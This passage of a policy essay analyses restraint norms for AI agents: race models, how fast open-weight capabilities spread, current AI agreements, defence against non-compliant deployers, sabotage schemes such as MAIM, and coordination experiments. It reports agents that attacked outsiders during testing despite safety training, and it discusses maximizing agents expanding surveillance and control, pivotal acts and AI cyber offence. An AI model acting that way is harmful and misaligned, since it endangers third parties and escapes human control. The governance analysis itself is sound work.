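| 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

More teams usually mean more risk, so Armstrong and colleagues favour mergers between teams. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

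If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it chooses only as much safety as its lead over the runner-up allows. The runner-up therefore affects the risk even though it builds nothing. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk is 70%. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe and still win.

Judging by public rankings, this last version is the closest to the present. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports October 2026 scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55. Another Anthropic model and the leading models from OpenAI and Google all scored 53. These scores can't be converted into the theoretical model's units, but that model predicts little safety when the lead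 is narrow.

The leading project matters most if the first dangerous system ends the race, either through a disaster or because its owner stops everyone else. Otherwise, the laggards matter most, because each project that later reaches the same capability adds a separate risk. Suppose 21 projects eventually get there, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 5% if the first project stops the others and 66% if it doesn't.

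In the first case, a restraint norm might need only the leader's compliance. But the leader can lose its position by complying, since in the model each unit of added safety lowers a team's score by one. A leader that complies alone makes the world safer only if it stays ahead. Otherwise a less careful team takes the lead, and that team's safety level counts instead.

### How fast capability spreads

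The lag between closed and open-weight models is the best public measure of how long a capability stays limited to a small group. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each major open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had since reached 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

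The lag at release has stayed between about two and six months since 2024, without a clear trend. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. But the group of capable deployers grows even if the lag never shrinks. If the lag stays at three months, anyone with enough hardware can run a model in April that does what a closed model could do in January.

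Estimates of how far open models lag vary with the measure. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, gives four to eight months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers of open models may be preparing them for the public tests, in which case the shorter figures overstate how well the models perform on unfamiliar tasks. The lag behind the best system in existence could also be longer because, as Raschka points out, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

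In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models lag the leading models by six to seven months in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is one of the two models that took over AISI's simulated network. If the lag holds, a downloadable model could take over that network by about April 2027. Some open models can already do real damage. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

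Falling prices enlarge the group further. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 attack on the simulated network would cost about $13 after one year and $1 after two. The saving matters most for additive harms, since the same budget would pay for 13 times as many attempts.

### What keeps the group small

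Few companies can buy the computing power needed to train one of the newest models. 佘 (2026) observes in the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Chinese developers have less computing power and money than their American rivals. Between late July and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Chinese developers brought out fast, cheap models but no flagship.

American companies had also strengthened their defences against distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. Some observers expected this to stop the Chinese companies from catching up, but 佘 considers Kimi K3.1 Pro a counterexample because Moonshot improved its model anyway. That is decent evidence that the defences didn't block progress, though they may have slowed it.

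Running a large model takes much less computing power than training it, but more than most people own. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Even heavily compressed, to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. A hobbyist would have to rent the hardware or pay a company that runs the model. Those companies could refuse to run agents without limits, but if a single one agreed to, users could move to it, which would undo the effect of the other companies' refusal.

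Secrecy keeps the group small only while nobody steals or publishes the parameters. Few developers have new capabilities to publish. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models, of which only 23 beat every earlier open model. A few publishers therefore decide when thousands of deployers gain a capability. Publication is also a case of the unilateralist's curse, because one publisher can release a capability even if the others decline to, and nobody can recall the copies.

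Suppose five companies have a dangerous capability for six months, and then somebody publishes a model that gives it to 195 more deployers. In the earlier table, the chance of at least one defection rises from 10% to 98%. Full compliance by the first five would have given only six months of protection. For lasting protection, a norm would also have to cover the publication of such models or the hardware they run on.

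Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies with closed models could stay ahead where they can train directly on feedback from their users, and that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automated work. If both predictions are right, the group able to cause a catastrophe could remain fairly small while the group able to cause everyday harm keeps growing.

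### Who the current agreements cover

No existing agreement covers the whole capable group, even for the newest models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses that term for AI in general, dates from 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, but the Accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).

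The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). But Moonshot and Amazon, which make the two open-weight models that lead Raschka's ranking, did not sign the Accord. It therefore covers most of the leading closed models but not the developers whose decisions do most to enlarge the group that has to comply.

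The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. It acknowledges that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Six countries and ten companies signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that signed, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call is too weak.

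Anthropic's framework of June 2026 instead proposes a law covering every developer above a certain size. As Amodei describes it in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, outside experts would test any model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Companies would also have to protect their models against theft, which would help keep the group that has to comply small.

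| Arrangement | Includes | Leaves out | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Amazon, Microsoft and all Chinese developers | Internal controls, audits, board oversight |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic | The United States, China, Google and Meta | Shutdown mechanisms, outside testing "where appropriate", incident alerts |
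| Anthropic's proposal | Developers of models above a compute threshold, if it became law | Smaller models, and foreign ones beyond the law's reach | Outside tests for four dangers, security against theft |

A size threshold spares small companies and concentrates enforcement on the developers most likely to have dangerous models. But it is based on computing power, which is only a proxy for what a model can do. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, then after two years a model trained with a ninth of the threshold amount could do what once required the full amount, and the law wouldn't require anyone to test it. To keep covering such models, the government would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring more developers under the law.

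Amodei compares today's models to aeroplanes, which regulators test before they carry passengers, and says future ones may be more like nuclear material that somebody could turn into a weapon. The two comparisons imply different relationships between overall safety and the share of deployers that comply. One airline's crash doesn't bring down the others, so inspecting 90% of airlines prevents most of the deaths that inspection could prevent. But if 90% of nuclear material is guarded, the remaining 10% could still be enough for a bomb.

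None of the three is a restraint norm. Their signatories show which companies and states will accept some common rules, but not how many would give up maximizing agents. No government has proposed such a norm to Moonshot or OpenAI, so neither has agreed to one or refused it. The shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call come closest, since they would let people stop an agent that went too far. But a company could keep all its promises under the Accord and the Call while running an agent instructed to raise profit without limit.

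## Can strong defenders make up for those who do not comply?

Companies and states that follow a restraint norm can also try to protect themselves, and perhaps everybody, from those that refuse it. In the formula for k defectors, persuasion lowers k, while defence lowers p, the per-defector risk. Ten defectors with a p of 0.1 carry a total risk of 65%. If better defences cut p to 0.01, the risk falls to

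1 − (1 − 0.01)^10 = 9.6%.

Persuading nine of the ten to comply would achieve about the same. Defence has the advantage of working even when nobody knows who the defectors are, and it also helps when a compliant deployer's agent goes wrong. But it has to improve as the number of defectors grows, because with 100 defectors at a p of 0.01, the risk is back up to 63%.

This assumes that each defector has a separate chance of getting past the defence. Suppose instead that p is 0.1 without the defence, and that the defence has a 90% chance of stopping everyone and a 10% chance of stopping nobody. The average p is again 0.01, but the total risk is 6.5% with ten defectors and can't exceed 10% however many there are.

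### What one defender can do for everyone

If one company writes a patch for a flaw in a widely used program, every user can have it and a second patch adds nothing, so this stage of the defence is best-shot. But each user still has to install the patch, and how much a few failures to install it matter depends on what the attacker needs.

Suppose 1,000 companies use the program and each independently has a 1% chance of not having installed the patch. An attacker who needs only one break-in will almost certainly find an unpatched company, since 1 − 0.99^1000 is above 99.99%. If the harm is proportional to the number of companies the attacker can enter, the patch has removed 99% of it. If a catastrophe requires 50 break-ins through this flaw, the patch has made it practically impossible, because only about ten companies are still vulnerable.

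A strong defender removes the weakest-link problem only if its protection reaches people who do nothing themselves. Otherwise, safety depends on every potential victim taking action to be protected, instead of on every deployer of AI agents complying with the limits. Potential victims are much more numerous than deployers, but they usually have a better reason to cooperate.

### The case for resilience

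The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most of the effort into defence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting how many parties can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open-weight models. A restraint norm limits what deployers do with a model, not who may have one. But if a single defector could cause a catastrophe, enforcing the norm might require the same controls.

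Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in part, that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. An attacker who wants to trick a company's employee may ask one model to summarise public profiles and another to write a persuasive email, but marketing staff make the same requests. They conclude that the main defences have to be where the attack arrives: email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorized access, and trained staff. These defences work whichever model the attacker used, including one from a supplier that refuses to comply.

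They also expect AI to help defenders, who can search their own systems for flaws and fix them before attackers find them. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. Nonproliferation could deprive defenders of this help while determined attackers trained their own models. It could also leave most businesses dependent on a few models, so one flaw would expose all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

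Narayanan and Kapoor think the same defences would protect against an AI that pursues the wrong goal, a danger they consider speculative. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. They also expect agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

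The July 2026 incidents count partly against this. The agents that attacked outsiders were highly effective, and safety training had not prevented the attacks. But people caught the attacks during testing, which is roughly when Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to discover such behaviour. Their argument about adoption is weakest for a non-compliant deployer that skips the tests, because only the defences around the agent's targets would then be left to stop an attack.

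Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models and making AI widely available for defence, could make a superintelligence harder to control. In the formula, these measures may lower p but raise k, the number of defectors. If they halved p from 0.01 to 0.005 and tripled k from ten to 30, total risk would rise from 9.6% to 14%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

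A 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, describes nonproliferation as brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. The major objection to resilience, according to the follow-up, is that it needs action and investment from "a much wider set of actors" (quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes). A few AI companies could agree on a rule in one meeting, while hospitals, banks and power companies would each need money and staff to protect themselves.

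### Adapting before a capability spreads

A more detailed account of what those organizations could do comes from Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and who has them. It can take effect at three points:

- Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, for example through international agreements to prosecute cyberterrorists.
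- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by finding and fixing flaws in a power company's software.
- Remedy limits the damage after an attempt succeeds, for example with backup power for hospitals.

A hospital with backup power stays open even if the electricity company took no precautions. The backup power serves the same purpose as the wall that a cautious islander builds along his inland border.

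The effects of the three measures multiply. If each halved the chance that the chain of events continued, p would fall by a factor of eight, from 0.1 to 0.0125, and the risk from ten defectors would fall from 65% to 12%. The reduction would be smaller if the measures tended to fail together, as they might, because an attacker skilled enough to avoid detection is probably also better at defeating backups.

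Bernardi and colleagues also apply the scheme to gradual loss of control. Regulators could limit automation in high-stakes roles until the systems prove trustworthy, require human approval for some decisions, and remove AI decision-makers that cause harm. They present these measures as illustrations and make no claim about how well they would work. They also warn that AI may change faster than institutions can respond (societies took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking), and that some damage may be permanent if it goes unchecked even briefly.

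How long defenders have to prepare depends on how fast capabilities spread. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) calls the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer." During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner argues against trying to extend it indefinitely because each capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

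A simple calculation shows what a buffer is worth. Suppose power companies need T months to fix their systems, working at a steady rate from the day the capability appears, and attackers get it after b months. Adding up the unprotected share over time, the exposure that remains, compared with having no buffer, is

(1 − b/T)^2.

With T = 24 months and a buffer of six months, close to Epoch AI's estimate of how far downloadable models lag in cybersecurity, 56% of the exposure remains. With a 12-month buffer, 25% remains. An incomplete norm that only delayed the spread by six months, extending the buffer from six months to 12, would cut the remaining exposure by more than half. The benefit is smaller if one unprotected company is enough for a catastrophe, because the danger lasts until the slowest company has finished. The delay would then shorten the dangerous period only from 18 months to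 12.

Toner supports such delays, along with better forecasts, which let defenders start earlier. She doesn't think the strategy is certain to work, and she restricts it to misuse by people. The restriction matters because a maximizing agent could itself be the leading model. It could then cause harm inside the company that built it before anyone else knew what it could do, so defenders would have no buffer.

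### Attacks that ordinary security would stop

Some evidence from cybersecurity supports the optimists. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Britain's NCSC wrote in November that good practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen from attackers using AI agents. Martin also reports that most of the break-ins by AI models during security tests last summer relied on basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

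But organizations have known about good practice for years, and many still don't follow it. An exposed access key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can now find it in minutes. Attackers reportedly used Artex, the most prominent of the current attack programs, to compromise the European Commission in October. The NCSC's finding also covers only detected attacks, and it offers little evidence about the best models, which have taken over a hardened test network that had no defenders. In December the agency's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the latest models change every organization's risk calculation.

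### Why attackers may keep the advantage

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that well-behaved AIs could protect the world from out-of-control ones. In his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, he argues that attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders are held back by the law and their own caution. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.

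At first sight, the arithmetic of repeated attempts supports him. A defence that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail at least once in 100. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the simulated network, 100 attempts would cost less than $17,000.

However, an attacker also has to stay hidden. If defenders have a 5% chance of identifying and stopping him after each failed attempt, he has a 17% chance of eventually succeeding, even if he would otherwise keep trying forever. If they have a 50% chance, his falls to 2%. One detection can be enough to stop him, but only if somebody is able to act on it, so detection helps much less against an agent that runs on its owner's computers in a country that won't cooperate.

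Defenders also have trouble using AI as freely as attackers do. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explains why in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). As Martin recounts the argument, an attacking agent gets a clear signal when its method works, while a defending agent may get no evidence of whether it prevented anything. An attacker loses little when an attack fails, but a defensive mistake can shut down the defender's own business, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Chismon considers safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem, and he expected AI-assisted attacks to increase, as they then did.

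Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI favours defenders doesn't directly contradict this. They mostly discuss how defenders find flaws, and software makers issued fixes at a record rate over the summer. Chismon discusses working systems, where someone has to install the fixes and respond to intruders. Defenders could gain in the long run and still be worse off for the next few years, which is when a restraint norm would have to work.

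The legal constraint is more serious when the threat has to be stopped at its source. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that, among AIs capable of taking over the world, a defensive one under human control would have to obey the law because its owners would be liable for its actions. A company can block a hostile agent from its own network, but it can't lawfully break into a data centre abroad to switch the agent off. Governments have wider powers and can change the law, so the constraint is probably more a delay than a permanent barrier. But a government that needs a month to authorize a response is little help against an attack that takes 15 hours.

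### Software and pathogens

How much one strong defender can do also depends on how easily others can copy its work.

| | Flaw in software | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| What one defender can supply | A correction | A vaccine or treatment |
| What it takes to copy | A download | Factories, transport and medical staff |
| What others have to do | Install it | Take it, and limit contact until it arrives |
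| Possible remedy | Restore data from backups | Treat the sick, though deaths are permanent |

Even software defence takes time. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is, and GLM 5.3, an open model, has proved able to exploit this before users are safe. But an automatic update can protect millions of computers within days, including those whose owners never heard of the flaw.

A pathogen spreads while defenders are still making the vaccine. If infections double every week and a vaccine takes 14 weeks, the outbreak grows about 16,000-fold in that time. If masks and early isolation stretch the doubling time to two weeks, it grows 128-fold. Simple measures that slow the spread can matter more than a somewhat faster vaccine, which is a reason to stockpile protective equipment and monitor disease, as Toner suggests. She offers her list as a sketch, not as expert advice.

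Vaccination can contain an outbreak even if a few people refuse, because only a threshold share of the population needs to be immune. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, the outbreak starts to shrink once two thirds of people are immune.

Preventing the attack leaves less room for non-compliance. Narayanan and Kapoor would stop bioterrorists, with or without AI, by controlling dangerous materials and equipment, and Toner includes screening by companies that make DNA to order. If 95% of those companies refuse dangerous orders, an attacker can look for one of the other 5%, and one can be enough. Screening is therefore a weakest-link good too, so strong defence against pathogens would still need near-universal compliance, though from DNA suppliers instead of AI deployers.

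### Does the defender have to break the norm?

A limited-ambition agent can be as capable as a maximizing one. A defender might tell it to search one program for flaws for up to 48 hours, write corrections, send them to the program's maintainers and stop. Toner discusses using the best models this way to defend against attacks by weaker ones, and thinks it can work to some extent in some cases. This defense depends on compliant deployers having the better models, and on people using the results before noncompliant deployers catch up.

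Fast responses are harder to fit within such limits, but it is possible. Chismon's post includes a framework for judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A hospital using it might let an agent disconnect one suspicious laptop for an hour, but require a person's approval before the agent shuts down the whole network.

The difficulty comes with a job such as making sure that nobody anywhere builds a dangerous agent. Like Bostrom's paperclip counter, a maximizing agent could never be certain that it had finished, so it might keep extending its surveillance and control. The forum discussion *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is about whether someone would need to carry out a "pivotal act", a decisive action that prevents others from building dangerous AI. One commenter suggests that preventing any other AI from gaining control of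 the world in the foreseeable future might be much easier than gaining control of it forever. Such prevention is also closer to a bounded task, especially if it has an end date and a limited list of targets.

Suppose a defender runs a maximizing agent anyway. It cuts each defector's p from 0.1 to 0.01, but has a yearly chance d of causing a catastrophe itself. The total risk is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^k(1 − d).

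With ten other defectors, this is better than no defence if d is below 61%, but with only one, d has to be below 9%. The temptation to break the norm therefore grows with the number of deployers who have already broken it. But if a limited-ambition defender could cut p to 0.02 at negligible risk, the total risk with ten defectors would be 18%, and the maximizing defender would be better only if d were below about 10%.

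The calculation also changes if states don't trust each other's defenders and each runs its own. With ten defectors, one maximizing defender with d = 0.05 brings the total risk to 14%. If ten states each run one, and the extra nine don't reduce p any further, the total risk is 46%, because best-shot protection needs only one provider and each extra defender adds its own danger.

### Sabotage by a strong state

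A powerful state might not need an AI defender if it could stop dangerous projects before they finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds on this idea by proposing a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* describes the system as states limiting their own AI development and threatening sabotage to make rivals do the same. MAIM would make enforcement close to best-shot, because one state that could reliably disable any forbidden project would protect everyone, including countries that contributed nothing.

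*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and deliberately corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip factories. The precedents it cites include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. North Korea still built nuclear weapons, so sabotage may do no more than delay a determined state.

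MAIM also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear states deter attacks by threatening to retaliate afterwards, whereas AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that retaliation isn't the core of MAIM. A state has to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds. If the state has an 80% chance of noticing a dangerous project in time and an 80% chance of stopping one it has noticed, it has a 64% chance of stopping each project. Ten projects, each with a p of 0.1 before any sabotage, would then still carry a total risk of 31%.

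Both probabilities may be lower in practice. MIRI argues that the limits a project must not cross are unclear and hard to monitor, and that states may not believe a rival could halt their progress. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that a victim may be unable to tell who attacked it. Unclear limits can also lead a state to sabotage a rival by mistake, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. If each of five states has a 5% chance per year of wrongly deciding that a rival has crossed a limit, there is a 23% chance each year that at least one of them attacks without good reason.

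Better security could make the arrangement more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes. But companies need strong security to prevent the theft of their models, and a state can't easily ask its rivals for security that stops theft but still allows sabotage.

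Critics at the research organization RAND also call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the coercive state is the one seeking total dominance through superintelligence. That is a reasonable argument against a government making such a bid, but it would hardly justify bombing a company whose sales agent has an unlimited profit target. Sabotage also works much better against a few large data centres than against a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

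## Do groups reach full compliance when the weakest member decides?

Neither defence nor sabotage reliably removes the need for nearly everyone to comply, so much depends on how people behave when a single exception could spoil the result. Economic theory predicts that they will contribute more readily under the weakest-link rule than under summation, where contributions add up. Somebody who contributes nothing can free-ride under summation, but under the weakest-link rule he hurts himself too, like an islander who skimps on his dike and floods his own house. The theory predicts the most free-riding under best-shot, where one contributor is enough and each person hopes it will be somebody else.

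Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in two-player games under all three rules. When the players took turns, the results strongly confirmed the theory. When they chose at the same time, they got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal. According to Gillet and Van Vugt, the prediction also does well with three players but less well in larger groups.

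### Fifteen players and one minimum

The best-known test with larger groups is a 1990 experiment by the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, describes the design. In each round, 14 to 16 players chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other, and each player earned, in dollars,

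0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. When all players choose the same number, whichever it is, nobody gains by changing alone. Raising your choice by one loses ten cents, and lowering it by one saves ten cents but loses twenty because the minimum falls.

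In the first round, 31% of the players chose 7 and 2% chose 1. The experimenters announced the lowest effort after every round, and within ten rounds the groups had fallen to the worst outcome. *When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), reports that other researchers found the same decline in groups as small as six. Pairs who stayed together reached the best outcome, while players who got a new partner each round showed little trend in either direction.

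Group size matters because the more members there are, the surer each must be of every other. Suppose a player is deciding between 7 and 1 and expects everyone else to choose one or the other. Choosing 7 earns $1.30 if all the others do the same and $0.10 if they don't, while choosing 1 earns a certain $0.70. Choosing 7 therefore earns more on average only if there is more than a 50% chance that all the others choose 7. With one partner, the player has to be more than 50% sure of that partner. With 14 others who choose independently, he has to be about 95% sure of each, and with 99 others, more than 99% sure. A group can therefore fail even if nobody is selfish or careless, because members doubt each other or think that the others might have doubts.

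In a related experiment, everyone's pay depended on the median effort of nine players, so one doubter could do little damage. Those groups stayed at their starting median instead of falling to the lowest effort level. But Devetag and Ortmann point out that players in that experiment also faced heavier penalties for straying from the group, so the median rule may not explain all of the difference.

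Devetag and Ortmann think people have made too much of the early failures. They conclude that such failures are probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it, because later experiments found many ways to prevent them. Several of these bear on a restraint norm:

- When Van Huyck and his colleagues removed the cost of choosing a higher effort than the minimum, players quickly moved to the best outcome. When the cost came back, effort collapsed again, so a good record built up while compliance was free didn't protect the group later.
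- Groups that started small and added members slowly kept their effort high, provided that each newcomer learned about the group's earlier success.
- Simple messages such as "I intend to play 7" helped, even though nobody had to keep to them.

Selling places in the game also worked. Crawford describes auctions in which 18 people bid for nine places in the median game. All eight groups reached the best outcome within five rounds, whereas all six groups without an auction had settled on something worse. People who expected little of the others wouldn't pay to play, and the winners could infer from a high price that the others were optimistic too. An expensive licence might sort AI deployers in a similar way, but a deployer without one could still run a maximizing agent, whereas people who lost the auction could no longer affect the result.

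### When nobody knows how much is enough

In those games, the players knew exactly what each level of effort would achieve. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, studied what happens when players lack that knowledge. Groups of ten students in Vienna each had 20 tokens, worth €6 if they kept them all. Each contributed token paid five cents to every member, and everybody lost €15 if the group missed its target. Under the weakest-link rule, each player had to contribute at least the target. Under summation, the group's total had to reach ten times that amount.

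Some groups knew that the target was 15 tokens each. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be any number within a range. The players exchanged non-binding pledges before they decided. The table gives the average chance of reaching the target.

| Target per player | Weakest-link | Summation |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 15 | 90% | 60% |
| Somewhere from 14 to 16 | 46% | 74% |
| Somewhere from 10 to 20 | 15% | 50% |

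The top row supports Hirshleifer. When the target was known, 99% of the players under the weakest-link rule gave at least 15 tokens. Giving 15 tokens instead of none cost a player €2.75, after subtracting his own share of the return, and saved him €15 if the other nine did the same.

With the widest range, the average contribution hardly changed, but the spread of contributions did. Of the 100 players under the weakest-link rule, 17 gave fewer than 15 tokens, and five of those gave nothing. Four of the ten groups had no chance of reaching the target, because at least one member had given less than its lowest possible value. Under summation, generous players could make up for such members.

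Theory had suggested the opposite. Under summation with a wide range, each extra token only slightly improves the group's chance, so a selfish player should keep it. Under the weakest-link rule, each player's contribution still matters a great deal if the others contribute. An earlier experiment by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had found that uncertainty cut the success rate under summation from 80% to 7%. Carlsson and colleagues suspect that trust explains the difference, since their players mostly kept their pledges while those in the earlier experiment gave about half of what they had promised. So the results in the summation column may not hold for groups whose members trust each other less. The weakest-link result comes from only eight to ten groups per row, but a fall from 90% to 15% is too large to attribute to chance.

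Pledges made the most difference in weakest-link groups, where every member had to succeed. These groups reached a known target 90% of the time with pledges and 30% without them. When the target was uncertain and its possible range was widest, they reached it 15% of the time with pledges and 2% without.

Nobody knows how tight the limits on an AI agent have to be, so a restraint norm looks more like the bottom row than the top one. A rule that every agent must stop after 48 hours and spend no more than £2,000 would at least give deployers a common target, unlike a rule that agents must be "sufficiently limited". But a precise limit could be too loose, in which case deployers could all comply and still have a catastrophe. The players in Vienna who knew the target didn't face this risk, because they also knew that meeting it would work.

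### One careless airline

The games leave out a reason to give up on safety that applies only to disasters. Economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal explain it with airlines deciding whether to pay for baggage screening. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but airlines hardly ever screen bags that arrive from other carriers. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and reached the aircraft in London via Frankfurt.

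*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) gives an example of two airlines, with deliberately large numbers. An airline that doesn't screen bags has a 20% chance of losing its own plane to a bag it checked in, and a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. A lost plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening saves 200 on average, which is more than it costs. If the other airline doesn't, screening saves only 180, because there is still a 10% chance that a transferred bomb destroys the plane. It is therefore stable for both airlines to screen, at a cost of 185 each, or for neither to screen, at an average cost of 280 each.

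The same reasoning applies to a deployer that would suffer a loss V in an AI catastrophe. By the earlier formula for the marginal defector, complying lowers the chance of a catastrophe by p(1 − p)^k when k others defect, where p is the per-defector risk. If complying costs the deployer G in lost profit, it is worthwhile as long as

p(1 − p)^k · V > G.

At p = 0.1, complying is worth 10% of V if nobody else defects, 3.5% if ten others do, and 0.05% if 50 do. If G is 5% of V, a deployer complies when at most six others defect. If eight of 21 deployers are defecting, the other 13 have no reason to comply, and all 21 end up defecting. But if somebody persuades two of the eight to comply, it becomes worthwhile for the remaining six to comply too.

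When the risk per defector is as low as p = 0.001, each deployer's choice hardly depends on what the others do, so a change by some deployers would not tip the rest. Tipping therefore matters mainly when the risk per defector is high.

If the parties differ, some have much more influence than others. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, show that a single firm can sometimes tip all the rest, and that the most influential firms are in some cases those that endanger others most. For example, a deployer with a p of 0.5 halves the value of everyone else's restraint by defecting. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, add that the smallest group able to tip the others is also the cheapest to win over. That favours starting with a few large deployers, or with a supplier whose customers run many agents, over recruiting as many signatories as possible.

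How much other people's carelessness weakens the reason to take precautions depends on the kind of damage. A bomb can destroy only one airline's plane, and in Kunreuther and Heal's model even a very large number of careless airlines can remove at most 63% of the value of screening. A computer virus can infect every machine on a network, so the reason to protect one's own machine shrinks towards nothing as the number of unprotected machines grows. An AI catastrophe that hit everybody would be more like the virus.

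### Treaties between unequal countries

So far, all the parties have wanted roughly the same thing, but countries often don't. In *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, Caparrós and Finus (2020) analyze how such differences affect a treaty. If countries are identical, they all prefer the same level of the public good, and in theory each will provide it without a treaty. If they differ, the least interested country determines the level, as the least motivated party does in Varian's model.

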